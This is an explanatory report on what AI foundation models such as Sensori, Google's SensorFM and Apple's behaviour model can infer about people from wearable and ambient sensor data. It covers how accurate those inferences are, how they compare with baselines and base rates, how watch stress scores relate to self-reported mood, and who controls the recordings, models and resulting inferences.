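# What AI systems can infer about people from passive sensor data, and who controls it

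## From sensor signal to a claim about a person

Passive sensor data are recordings that a device makes without any deliberate act by the person recorded. A watch logs the pulse of a sleeping wearer, a phone logs its own position, and a Wi-Fi router registers how a body in the room disturbs its radio waves. People wear or carry some of these devices, while others, called ambient sensors, sit in the surroundings and record whoever is there. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 figure that roughly one in three online adults worldwide owns a smartwatch.

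An inference is a claim about a person that a model derives from data that does not state it. For example, watches have no smoking sensor, but a model can give a wearer a score for smoking because smokers' daily movements differ on average from other people's. A single accuracy figure is rarely enough to determine how much to trust such a score.

### What the sensors measure

The green light on the back of a watch is part of an optical pulse sensor, which uses a technique called photoplethysmography. The sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, so the reflection dims with each heartbeat, as *Optical Biosensors* explains. Software uses the timing of those dips to calculate heart rate, and from there estimates heart-rate variability and sleep. Movement easily corrupts the signal. Apple Watch takes its background readings when the arm is fairly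 still, for 60 seconds at a time, several times a day. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* (Charlton, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts still disagree about the signal's exact origin in the body.

A wrist-worn accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, including the effect of gravity, so its signal reflects the angle of the wrist as well as its movement. Skin conducts electricity better when it is sweaty, so skin-conductance sensors roughly track bodily arousal. Fear, excitement and a hot room can all raise skin conductance, so a rise doesn't identify a particular emotion.

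Phones add location, from which software computes measures such as time spent at home. *PULSE* (2026) describes earlier work in which such measures correlated with the severity of depressive symptoms. Microphones pick up speech and also reveal when a conversation is taking place. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) used phone cameras to capture people's candid smiles during ordinary phone use and treated the smiles as a sign of positive feeling. Days with more smiling also had more physical activity and light exposure, but the effects were small.

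Ambient sensors work without a device on the body. A person walking through a room reflects and blocks radio waves, and a receiver can log the change. *BCG-FM* (2026), from Eight Sleep, uses a pressure-sensitive element in the bed that records heartbeat and breathing every night.

### From a day of wrist movement to a score

Wang and colleagues built a model called Sensori and published enough of it for readers to trace the path from sensor signal to a claim about a person. Their volunteers wore an accelerometer on the wrist for about a week. After cleaning the signal, the researchers kept ten readings a second, so one day yields 864,000 readings per axis, or about 2.6 million across all three axes.

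The older way to handle such a signal is to compute features, quantities that someone has chosen in advance and defined by a recipe. Doherty, Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Population Assessment of Physical Activity Using Wrist Worn Accelerometers*, used this one, with x, y and z in units of gravity:

activity = average of max(0, √(x² + y² + z²) − 1)

The method takes the size of the acceleration, subtracts gravity and averages what is left. This reduced a median of 58.6 million readings per person to one figure for how much that person moved in a week. The figure is useful (it was about 7.5% lower per decade of age), but it can't distinguish a tremor from a brisk walk because both are averaged together.

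Sensori learns which features to use during training. One network turns each minute of data into a list of numbers, and the model averages these lists over five-minute spans, giving 288 lists for the day. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, then relates each span to the others. A final averaging step produces the embedding, a list of 768 numbers that summarizes the day. None of these numbers has a label such as "sleep" or "walking".

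At this stage, the network was trained on two tasks, using 502,823 days of movement data from 91,037 people in Britain and China, without any diagnoses. In one task, the software hid half of the five-minute pieces and the network had to pick out what belonged in the gaps. In the other, the network learned to produce similar embeddings for two days from the same person and dissimilar ones for days from different people. A large model trained on unlabelled data in this way, which can then be adapted to many tasks, is called a foundation model.

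The last part, the prediction head, is tiny by comparison. For smoking it looks like this:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₇₆₈z₇₆₈ + u₁·age + u₂·sex + u₃·BMI))

The z's are the embedding, averaged over a person's days. The last three terms are the person's age, sex and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). These are not sensor data, but Wang and colleagues gave them to the head along with the embedding to predict smoking. They fitted the weights w and u and the constant b to people whose smoking status they already knew, then applied the formula to other people. In the fitting, they gave smokers and non-smokers equal total weight, as if half the population smoked. The raw score therefore overstates the chance of smoking wherever smokers are a minority, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance.

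### Old recordings, new questions

The British recordings date from 2013 to 2015. UK Biobank, a long-running health study of 500,000 volunteers, emailed 236,519 of them, and 106,053 agreed to wear a device. Doherty and colleagues describe the aim as measuring physical activity objectively, since most earlier studies had relied on what people said about their own exercise.

In 2026 Wang and colleagues used the same files to predict sex, smoking and more than 100 diseases, including schizophrenia and Parkinson's. When the volunteers posted their devices back, transformers had not been invented and many of the diagnoses had not been made. *Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection* describes how researchers linked the recordings to National Health Service records, identified people who were diagnosed with Parkinson's at least two years after their week of wear, and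 used their recordings as training examples for detecting the disease before diagnosis.

The volunteers had joined a study of health in general, so this need not have surprised them. But the same thing can happen to recordings that people provided for a much narrower purpose. Once an embedding exists, answering a new question requires only training a new head on some labelled examples.

The data a holder keeps limits what can be inferred later. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SensorFM, a model built on data from Google watches. To conserve battery and storage, the watches keep one-minute summaries and discard the raw signal. This removes most of the information about beat-to-beat changes in the pulse and sub-second movements, so later questions that depend on it mostly can't be answered.

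### What the accuracy figures mean

Most health results in this field are reported as an AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with a condition than to a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For sex, Sensori reached 0.996 among participants from Scotland, Wales and north-east England, areas that had supplied no training data, and 0.969 in China. For smoking, the prediction head also used age, sex and body mass index, and it reached 0.833 in Britain, ordering about five in six pairs correctly.

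For quantities such as age, researchers often report a correlation, r, between predicted and true values. Sensori's r for age was 0.837 in Britain. Its square, 0.70, is the share of the variation in age that the predictions account for. Identification studies report accuracy instead. In closed-set identification, the model matches each recording to one person on a fixed list of known people, and accuracy is the share of recordings it matches correctly. An accuracy figure means little without the length of the list, because a longer list makes the task harder and lowers the success rate of random guessing, from one in ten with ten people to one in a thousand with a thousand.

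Every one of these measures needs a baseline, a simple predictor that the sensor has to beat. Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, trained a model on pulse recordings from about 141,000 Apple Watch users. They compared its embeddings with a baseline of age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity and simple heart-rate statistics. Some of their AUCs, for conditions and habits that participants reported themselves:

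| Target | Pulse embedding | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes antidepressants | 0.837 | 0.658 | +0.179 |
| Smokes | 0.853 | 0.704 | +0.149 |
| Diabetes | 0.866 | 0.804 | +0.062 |
| Artery disease | 0.889 | 0.880 | +0.009 |
| Cancer | 0.799 | 0.802 | −0.003 |

Artery disease has the highest AUC of the five, but the sensor adds less to its prediction than to most of the others. Anyone who knew these people's age, sex, weight and heart rate could have predicted it nearly as well. Antidepressant use has a lower AUC, but the sensor adds more because the watch picks up information that the demographic facts don't contain.

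Wang and colleagues' disease results look similar in this respect. For these tests, they first trained Sensori further on disease labels. Their baseline used age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, drinking and smoking. Adding movement data clearly improved the AUC for 52 of 102 conditions, made it worse for three and left 47 without a clear change. The gains were largest for conditions that are expected to affect movement, such as multiple sclerosis (0.242) and Parkinson's (0.223).

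A weak baseline can also make a model look better than it is. Sensori scored 0.996 for sex, compared with 0.630 for an easily beaten baseline that used the mean and spread of acceleration. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) scored 0.931 for sex using simple weekly averages of 27 Apple health measures, although they note that some of those measures come from formulas that already use the wearer's age and sex.

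### Telling people apart and telling days apart

All the results so far are between-person predictions, which identify the people who have a condition. Within-person prediction means detecting when one person's state changes, and a model that is good at between-person prediction can be useless for this. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), stable differences between students accounted for 53% to 91% of the variation in the health measures, with the 91% coming from a measure of heart-rate variability. A model could do well on such measures by ranking students by their usual level, without detecting when any of them had a bad week.

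*Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis* (Rodríguez Rodríguez, 2026) compares ways of predicting students' happiness reports on a four-point scale. Predicting the overall average for everyone was off by 0.71 points, and a regression on sleep, phone use, stress and social contact did about as badly. Predicting each student's own average cut the error to 0.53 without any sensor data. The sample is very small (220 daily reports from 38 students, and only 65 complete days for the regression), and the personal average included the day being predicted, so 0.53 understates the error. The personal average is still the right baseline for judging any device meant to track mood.

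Some changes within a person can be detected from sensor data. Erturk and colleagues tried to detect pregnancy from a week of a wearer's data, and combining behavioural and pulse embeddings gave an AUC of 0.921, against 0.804 for the baseline. Pregnancy alters both the body and daily habits, so it should be one of the easier changes to detect. The study also counts diabetes status, taken from blood tests, as time-varying, but it changes slowly for most people, so a good score on that task probably depends a lot on differences between people.

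### A base-rate example

AUC measures how well a model ranks people by how likely they are to have a condition. To act on the ranking, someone has to choose a cut-off, and the results depend heavily on how common the condition is.

Take 10,000 people, of whom 10% have a condition. A test has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of those who have the condition, and 80% specificity, so it clears 80% of those who do not. (If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.88, near the top of the Apple table.)

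| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Does not have it | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,600 people flagged, 800 (31%) have the condition. More than two flags in three are wrong, so the result is a poor diagnosis, and a doctor could use it only to decide whom to examine properly.

An advertiser or an insurer, by contrast, doesn't need the flag to be right about any particular person. The flagged group has three times the average rate of the condition, and more than eleven times the 2.7% rate in the group the test cleared. An advertiser who pays per view and targets the flagged group gets three times as many relevant viewers for the same money. An insurer who raises prices for that group comes out ahead on average, but the 1,800 people flagged wrongly pay the higher price too.

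The contrast is greater for rarer conditions. About 0.2% of the UK Biobank participants had a Parkinson's diagnosis when they wore the device. If the same test were used on 10,000 such people, it would flag 2,012, of whom 16 would have Parkinson's. That is less than 1% of those flagged, but still four times the average rate.

### Who controls the recording, the model and the inference

Control means the practical power to collect, see, use, pass on, correct or delete something. It applies separately to the raw data, the model and the inference, which three different parties can control in Sensori's case. UK Biobank holds the British recordings and gives de-identified copies to approved researchers, who must agree in writing not to try to identify anyone and to use the data only for the approved project. The Oxford team controlled the model until it put the trained weights online for anyone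 to download. Whoever runs the model on a recording and keeps the output controls the inference.

A company with wrist recordings of its own customers would therefore not need UK Biobank's permission to run Sensori on them. It would need a prediction head, which it could train on public data. NHANES, a US government health survey, publishes accelerometer recordings together with participants' answers, and Wang and colleagues used it to fit heads for difficulty with walking between rooms (AUC 0.852) and with attending social events (0.828). Such use by a company is a possibility rather than a reported case, and accuracy might well drop on consumer watches, since the volunteers wore research-grade devices.

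Participants in Apple's study choose which types of data to share, and their consent terms do not allow the researchers to pass on the sensor data or, in the case of Erturk and colleagues' model, the weights. Withholding the weights prevents outsiders from misusing that model, but also from checking it.

Wearers can see and control less of their data than a watch's screen suggests. The watch shows heart rate and step count, but an embedding is a list of unlabelled numbers, and the wearer may never see a score computed on a server. Deleting the original recording does not by itself remove the embedding, the score or any effect the recording had on the model's weights. Whether the law counts each of these as personal or health data is a separate question.

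## Health from a wristwatch: Google's SensorFM

SensorFM is a foundation model for watch data that Google presented in July 2026. It learned from five kinds of wrist sensor worn by five million people, while Sensori learned from the wrist movements of about 91,000. Narayanswamy and colleagues believe this is the largest and most diverse wearable dataset used so far. They tested the model on 35 facts about other people, from blood sugar to employment. It predicted some of them well, but on several familiar health risks it did worse than a baseline that used only age, sex, body mass index and race.

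### Learning from hidden stretches

The training data come from people in more than 100 countries who wore a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch between September 2024 and September 2025. Google randomly selected ten weeks of data from each person. Software had already reduced the sensor signals to 34 numbers per minute. The optical pulse sensor supplies heart rate, heart-rate variability and blood oxygen, the accelerometer supplies steps and finer measures of movement, and the remaining sensors supply skin conductance, skin temperature and changes in altitude. Four of the 34 numbers are the seconds spent awake and in light, deep and REM sleep. No sensor measures sleep stages directly, so SensorFM's inferences depend partly on the output of an earlier algorithm.

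Google describes the dataset as more than a trillion minutes, but that figure can't be elapsed time. The paper also gives the size as 2 billion hours, which is 120 billion minutes, and the 175 million day-long samples in the largest training set add up to only 252 billion minutes. The total could reach a trillion only if each minute is counted several times, perhaps once per sensor.

One day of data forms a grid with 34 rows, one per signal, and 1,440 columns, one per minute. The training software cuts each row into 20-minute pieces, 2,448 in all, and hides many of them. Sometimes it hides 80% of the pieces at random. Sometimes it hides half of the day across all signals, as if the wearer had taken the watch off, or half of the signals for the whole day, as if those sensors had switched off. The network fills in the hidden pieces from what is left, and training adjusts it to make this error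 smaller:

error = average of (true value − filled-in value)², over the pieces that the software hid

Real recordings also have gaps, because batteries run down and people take their watches off to shower. Conventional methods either fill these gaps with guesses, which can bias the model, or discard the incomplete day. According to Google's announcement of the model, *SensorFM* (Liu and McDuff, 2026), the network treats real and artificial gaps alike, as missing data. But the error formula skips the real gaps, since nobody knows what the true values were.

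A model with this training can also estimate signals that a watch did not record. In one test, the researchers hid 20 of 26 signals, and the model estimated them with an error of 0.236, compared with 1.022 for filling in the average. It recovered roughly three quarters of the variation. The task is easier than it sounds, because several signals come from the same sensor and the visible ones may be closely related to the hidden ones. Still, a wearer who switches off one sensor may hide less than they expect.

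### Thirty-five tests

The test data come from 13,985 Americans in three Google studies: 1,655 people who took blood tests, 6,377 in a study of sleep and 5,953 in a study of mental health. For each person, the researchers took the mean and spread of the 768-number embedding across all days and compressed the result to 50 numbers. They fitted each linear prediction head on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that each person was in the test group once.

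They compared SensorFM with two baselines. One used the four basic facts, and the other used 680 hand-designed "engineered features", such as the average and the daily rhythm of each signal. The table gives selected results. Its SensorFM column shows results for the embedding without the four facts.

| Domain | Target | Measure | Four facts | Engineered features | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
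| Heart and lungs | High blood pressure | AUC | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| | Cardiovascular disease | AUC | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| | Respiratory condition | AUC | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.682 |
| | Framingham 10-year risk score | r | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.669 |
| Metabolism | Diabetes | AUC | 0.688 | 0.727 | 0.763 |
| | Pre-diabetes | AUC | 0.731 | 0.728 | 0.704 |
| | HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | r | 0.282 | 0.221 | 0.293 |
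| Mental health | Takes medication for depression or anxiety | AUC | 0.594 | 0.773 | 0.819 |
| | Depression score of 10 or more | AUC | 0.653 | 0.682 | 0.726 |
| | Anxiety score of 10 or more | AUC | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.698 |
| Sleep | Daytime impairment score | r | 0.344 | 0.310 | 0.448 |
| | Sleep disturbance score | r | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.390 |
| | Gets treatment for a sleep disorder | AUC | 0.653 | 0.610 | 0.649 |
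| Lifestyle | Has a job | AUC | 0.637 | 0.769 | 0.912 |
| | Smokes | AUC | 0.629 | 0.754 | 0.870 |
| | Has a disability | AUC | 0.600 | 0.702 | 0.753 |

The biggest gains over the four facts are mostly in predicting things other than disease, namely whether someone has a job, smokes, takes psychiatric medication or is on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes (0.814, against 0.589 for the four facts). A likely reason is that work and poverty shape when people get up, move and rest, which a watch records every minute. Employers, lenders and insurers might well care more about this information than about blood sugar.

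SensorFM predicted blood sugar itself poorly. Its predictions explained only about 9% of the variation in HbA1c between people (r = 0.293), so the model is far from a substitute for a blood test.

SensorFM beat the engineered features on 34 of 35 tasks, all but pre-diabetes. It did less well against the baseline of four facts. Narayanswamy and colleagues report 24 wins in 30 tasks, but their results list 31 tasks, with 24 wins and seven losses. Three of the losses are scores for the risk of heart disease, which doctors calculate with a formula that includes age and sex. The baseline is given both, whereas SensorFM has to work out a person's age from the sensor data. These three losses are therefore weak evidence about how well the watch senses the heart.

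That explanation doesn't cover the other four losses: pre-diabetes, high cholesterol, diabetes medication and treatment for a sleep disorder. These losses are small, between 0.004 and 0.027 in AUC, but some of the wins are just as small. Cardiovascular disease counts as a win at 0.712 against 0.701. Only about 35 of the 1,524 people in that test (2.3%) had a diagnosis, or about seven in each round of testing, so a difference of 0.011 is noise. When the researchers gave the head both the embedding and the four facts, its AUC for cardiovascular disease fell to 0.696, below the facts alone. Extra information should not make a well-fitted head worse, so there were probably too few cases to fit it properly.

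### More people or a bigger model

Google trained 16 versions of SensorFM, combining four model sizes with four amounts of data. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. These are the average AUCs over the 20 yes-or-no tasks:

| People in training data | 0.1 million parameters | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.664 | 0.687 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
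| 50,000 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.712 | 0.692 |
| 500,000 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| 5 million | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.716 | 0.752 |

The smallest model gained nothing from a thousandfold increase in data. The largest did badly when trained on 5,000 people, because a large model can fit the quirks of a small dataset instead of patterns that hold for other people. When model and data grow together, AUC rises from 0.664 to 0.752, and Liu and McDuff see no sign that the gains are leveling off. They describe the largest model's advantage over the smallest as a 9% gain, meaning that its AUC was 0.09 higher.

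In the last column, however, going from 500,000 people to five million raised the largest model's AUC by only 0.006. With 500,000 people, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters raised AUC by 0.036. Most of the final improvement therefore came from the bigger model. A still larger model might make better use of the extra 4.5 million people's data, but Google's experiments stop at about 100 million parameters. On these figures, a company with half a million wearers could come close to Google's accuracy.

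The four facts also became less useful as the models grew. Adding them raised the AUC for depression by 0.031 with the smallest model and by 0.004 with the largest. The largest model estimates age from sensor data with an average error of 3.9 years, and the correlation (r) for its estimates of both weight and body mass index is 0.809. A model like this can therefore estimate much of what someone withholds by leaving those fields blank in an app.

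### A classroom of agents

Each new question still needs a prediction head, and Google gave the job of designing it to AI agents in what it calls a classroom. The students were five versions of Gemini, Google's language model. Each received a description of the embeddings, the basic facts and the target, and was told to write a short program that learns from labelled examples and predicts the answer for new people. The software ran each program and scored it on people held back from the training examples. The student then received the score and revised its program, up to 20 times. In half of the experiments, students whose scores had stalled could look at one another's solutions. The search took 30,516 runs, or about 870 per target, and the final results come from people whose data was not used in it.

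The agents' heads beat the simple linear head on 16 of 20 yes-or-no tasks and 12 of 15 numerical ones. Most of the gains were small. For the yes-or-no tasks, the paper reports a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of cases that the head catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of the larger gains was for persistent stress, where F1 rose from 0.718 to 0.786. But 64.6% of the participants counted as stressed, so a classifier that flagged everyone would score 0.785. The agents may have built a better classifier than that, but the F1 score isn't enough to establish it.

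The clearest improvement was on a 10-year heart risk score, where r rose from 0.784 to 0.901. Both heads had the same four facts, but a simple linear head can only add up its inputs, while the agents were free to combine them. One head shown in the paper, for high blood pressure, multiplies age by sex and by body mass index. The improvement most likely came from the agents getting closer to the risk formula itself, rather than finding new signs of heart disease in the watch data.

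The classroom's low demand for computing power and labor matters more than its effect on accuracy. It ran on ordinary processors in Google Colab, a browser-based programming service. A data holder that already stores embeddings can add a prediction target by supplying a column of known answers and changing a few lines of the instructions. Narayanswamy and colleagues note that the method suits any task with a numerical score, so it isn't limited to health.

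Labels then become the main expense, and some are cheap. Participants in the mental health study filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and stress in return for an 11.5% chance of a $50 gift card, or an average of $5.75 per person. Whoever owns a trained head can run it on everyone whose embeddings they hold. Google does not report doing this to the five million people in the training data, but it has given SensorFM's predictions about 31 study participants to an AI health assistant, which a later section covers.

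*Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) uses a model trained in the same way as SensorFM's predecessor, on 40 million person-hours of Fitbit data, to help estimate a combined "health age" for the heart, kidneys and metabolism. Researchers had already used the same family of models to detect anxiety, high blood pressure and insulin resistance.

### Apple's model and the "92% accurate" pregnancy test

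Erturk and colleagues at Apple had built a comparable model a year earlier, trained on 15 million weeks of data from 161,855 volunteers. Its inputs are hourly values of 27 measures that Apple's software had already calculated, such as step count, walking speed and estimated fitness, so the researchers call it a model of behaviour.

The researchers trained their model to match recordings from the same person, a task Sensori also used. They also tried filling in hidden data, as Google does, but this worked badly, with an average error of 6.4 years in predicting age, compared with about 4 for their preferred method. They suspect that filling in gaps rewards a model for reproducing common measures and neglecting rare but informative ones, such as fitness estimates. The same general approach worked for SensorFM on Google's minute-by-minute signals, which suggests that the problem is the combination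 of method and data.

Of Apple's 57 tasks, 47 concern medical history and medication. The behaviour model beat its baseline on 39 of these, with a median gain of 0.017. This was smaller than Google's gains, but Apple chose a tougher baseline, which included weekly watch statistics as well as age, sex and body mass index. Behaviour helped most where one would expect, such as in estimating sleep. It accounted for 59% of the variation in how long people slept, compared with 11% for Apple's earlier pulse model, which uses only a few short recordings a day. Combining the two models gave the best result on 42 of the 47 tasks.

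The combined model achieved an AUC of 0.921 for pregnancy. NDTV's *Apple's New AI Model Can Detect Pregnancy With 92% Accuracy* misreported this as accuracy and credited it to behavioural data, which alone achieved an AUC of 0.864. AUC measures how well the model ranks pregnant weeks above other weeks, while accuracy is the share of all weeks it labels correctly. Only about 1% of the test weeks were pregnant ones, so a program that always answered "not pregnant" would be about 99% accurate without detecting any pregnancies.

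Fox News' *A man says his Apple Watch saved his life* made the same mistake with diabetes, infection and injury, reporting AUCs of 0.828, 0.763 and 0.688 as accuracies of 82%, 76% and 69%. It also suggested that changes in gait or bedtime could signal early pregnancy, which the study doesn't establish. Erturk and colleagues counted every week from nine months before delivery to one month after it as positive, so the AUC for pregnancy doesn't show how early the model can detect it.

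The pregnancy data are also limited, covering 430 pregnancies in 385 people. The combined model reached an AUC of 0.926 among white participants but 0.713 among Black participants, well below the simple baseline's 0.823 for that group. Both figures for Black participants are unreliable because they rest on only about 50 positive weeks, but an overall AUC above 0.9 still doesn't guarantee that the model works for everyone.

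### How far the results carry

Most of SensorFM's 35 targets are based on what people said about themselves. Narayanswamy and colleagues list 21 as self-reported, eight as questionnaire scores and six as laboratory tests. The smoking head, for example, was trained on answers to the question "Are you a smoker?", so it predicts who says yes. Some smokers say no, and the head can't learn to identify them because its labels count them as non-smokers.

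The people in the tests were also a narrow group. All lived in the United States, 79% were white and 4% were Black, and just 19 of the 13,985 were 80 or older. That is a serious gap for a model of heart disease and diabetes. The researchers always tested heads on new people, but those people came from the same three studies as the training examples and wore devices from the same maker. Narayanswamy and colleagues say the model may not transfer to other brands without further adaptation. More data may not solve this. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) warns that differences in hardware, placement and calibration may grow with scale instead of averaging out.

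Google presents the predictions as a way to decide who should get a proper test, and the results don't support any stronger use. The agents' head for cardiovascular disease reached an F1 of 0.128. If a head with that score caught half of all cases, about 93% of the people it flagged would not have the disease. All the evaluations compare different people, so they can't show whether SensorFM would detect someone becoming ill. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) argues that the field should move towards models that follow people over time.

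### Who has the data, and on what consent

The main obstacle to building such a model is getting recordings from hundreds of thousands of people, which the companies that sell the watches already have. Computing power is a lesser obstacle. Apple's final training run took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

Researchers outside Google have far less data to work with. *OpenMHC* (2026) offers what it describes as the largest wearable health dataset broadly open to qualified researchers, with 11,894 participants and 67 million hours. Google's dataset has about 420 times as many people and 30 times as many hours. *OpenMHC* also publishes working versions of recent wearable models, including their weights, so outsiders can compare methods on the same data. Outsiders still can't use it to check Google's figures, because they would need SensorFM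 itself and data from the people Google tested it on. Another way around the shortage is to use simpler data. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (2026) introduces StepFM, a model built on step counts, and compares it with other wearable models on 21 health risks.

Apple and Google obtained different kinds of consent for their data. Apple's volunteers joined a named research study, run with the American Heart Association and a Boston hospital. Google's five million participants agreed to let their de-identified data be used for "research and development of new health and wellness products and services". Liu and McDuff's announcement describes this as health and wellness research and omits the products. An ethics board exempted the project from full review because it reused existing data.

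Google's wording states a purpose but doesn't specify what might be inferred. Someone who agreed to it in 2024 could not have known that the resulting model would be good at predicting who has a job or who is on Medicaid. The people who supplied those labels knowingly answered questions in separate studies. Their answers, combined with recordings from five million other people, produced prediction heads that could score any Fitbit wearer who was never asked those questions. Whether Google may use such scores outside health products depends partly on its commitments about Fitbit data, discussed later with the sale of driving records.

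## Mood and stress: what watches miss

Garmin watches show wearers a stress score from 0 to 100. Researchers in the Netherlands compared that score with how stressed several hundred students said they felt, and found almost no connection. But SensorFM did fairly well at identifying people with high depression scores from similar data. Both results can be right, because SensorFM compared people with one another, while the Dutch study also followed each student from one survey to the next.

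### Three months of surveys

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a Leiden University project that aims to build an early warning system for depression. Students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered up to 352 short surveys on their phones. Four times a day they rated statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Many skipped surveys or left the watch off, so the researchers dropped anyone with less than a quarter of the possible data. That left 781 of the 1,193 students for the analysis of tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

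The watch produces a stress score every three minutes from heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement. For tiredness, the researchers used "Body Battery", a second Garmin score that is supposed to track the body's energy reserves. For sleep, they compared the hours the watch recorded with the student's answer to "Last night, I slept well". Slightly simplified, their model was:

watch measure = a + b × (answer − student's own average answer) + c × (student's own average answer) + time of day

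Here b is the within-person effect, which measures how the watch measure changes when a student feels more stressed than usual. The between-person effect, c, indicates whether students who feel more stressed in general also have higher watch scores. The model gives each student a separate a and b, so b can be positive for one student and negative for another.

| | Change in watch measure per point on the survey | Standardized effect | Students with b in the wrong direction |
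|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 20 minutes more sleep | 0.26 | about 6% |
| Tiredness | 1.55 points less Body Battery | −0.082 | about 17% |
| Stress | 0.49 points more stress score | 0.026 | about 35% |

The standardized effect measures both variables in standard deviations, so the three rows are comparable. The last column is estimated from how much b varies between students, which the model treats as a bell curve. For roughly a third of the students, then, the watch's stress score tended to fall slightly when they felt more stressed.

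The answers matched the watch data most closely for sleep, but an effect of 0.26 means they account for only about 7% of the night-to-night variation in recorded sleep. A closer match was unlikely, since people can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly.

The stress result is much weaker still. If a student went from "not at all" to "very much" stressed, the watch's score would rise by about 3 points out of 100. Time of day mattered far more, with scores about 23 points higher at the evening survey than at the first survey of the day. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of matching watch scores to survey answers, averaging the scores over anything from 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after each survey. The effect never rose above 0.67 points. The score was little better at telling students apart, since the between-person effect was also small and not statistically significant.

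### Whose fault is the mismatch?

The watch may be part of the problem. About 57% of the stress scores were between 0 and 25, which Garmin counts as no stress, and the distribution has an odd break at exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues suspect that the algorithm may be designed to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. They can't check because the company that wrote it hasn't published enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. The algorithm may also discard useful information. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues tested the same watch alongside a chest strap in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*. Plain heart rate had the strongest association with self-reported stress, and the Garmin score added very little, according to the 2026 review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*.

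The problem could also be the students' answers. One question is a crude measure of stress, and the average answer was 2.4 out of 7, which leaves little room to report feeling calmer than usual. But the same students rated their sleep on the same phones and the same scale, and those answers did correspond to the watch's readings. Their stress answers also varied about as much as their sleep answers (standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.21). Careless answering therefore can't easily explain why the effect was ten times smaller for stress than for sleep.

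The most convincing explanation is that the watch and the survey measure different things. Eiko Fried, who leads the Leiden project, points out in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* that the heart also speeds up with excitement or sexual arousal. Another Dutch study, *Are you stressed or just excited?*, surveyed 95 students five times a day for 28 days. The Garmin score was associated with moderate and strong positive emotions but not with negative ones. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same Garmin model recorded raised stress after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

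Research on stress in general fits this explanation. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* (2026) describes bodily and felt stress as distinct processes on different timescales, so the two often correlate only modestly, even with good instruments.

TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* defended the watch by arguing that Garmin uses "stress" to mean physiological stress. Garmin does describe the feature as a way to observe the body's fight-or-flight response. The defence is fair, but it also means the score is poor evidence of how anyone feels.

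The study excluded students with moderate or severe depression and those already in treatment for it, so the results can't show how well the watch would track stress in people who are seriously depressed. Among the students who remained, the watch tracked stress no better or worse in those with more depressive symptoms.

### A year with depressed patients

*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Leimhofer et al., 2026) studied the kind of people the Leiden project left out. Fifteen German patients with recurrent depression wore a Samsung watch and ran a phone app for up to a year. Every evening they rated two core symptoms, low mood and loss of interest, from 0 to 10 each, giving a daily total out of 20. The analysis covered 11 patients, because the other four provided fewer than 90 usable days.

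The researchers built a separate model for each patient from 130 measures, including sleep, movement, calls, app use and heart-rate variability. They trained each model on at least 60 days of data and tested it on up to the following 30 days, as if it were making real forecasts. The baseline was the patient's own average score in the training period.

The linear models beat the baseline in eight of the 11 patients, by 0.05 to 1.23 points on the 20-point scale. For six of those eight, the improvement was less than a quarter of a point. A non-linear type of model also beat the baseline in eight patients, though not exactly the same eight. No single kind of data was most useful for every patient.

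Even these gains may overstate what the sensors contribute. The models also received the date and how long the patient had been in the study, so they could track a slow rise or fall in symptoms without the watch. For the patient with the largest gain, the old average predicted later scores very badly, probably because that patient's usual level had shifted. An average of the most recent week might have removed much of that gain, but the study did not test one. The inputs also included short voice recordings that patients made on request, which are not passive data.

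Before the study, the researchers decided that a useful model should explain at least 30% of the variation, with an average error below one point. No patient's model met that standard. They then replaced it with a statistical test of whether a model beat the baseline at all, and they report the change openly. They say that beating the baseline does not make a prediction accurate enough for clinical use.

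For four patients, the gaps in the data helped the linear model. Depressed people may stop charging the watch or answering prompts, so missing data can itself be a sign of how someone is doing. Taking the watch off for a few days may therefore still reveal something about a patient.

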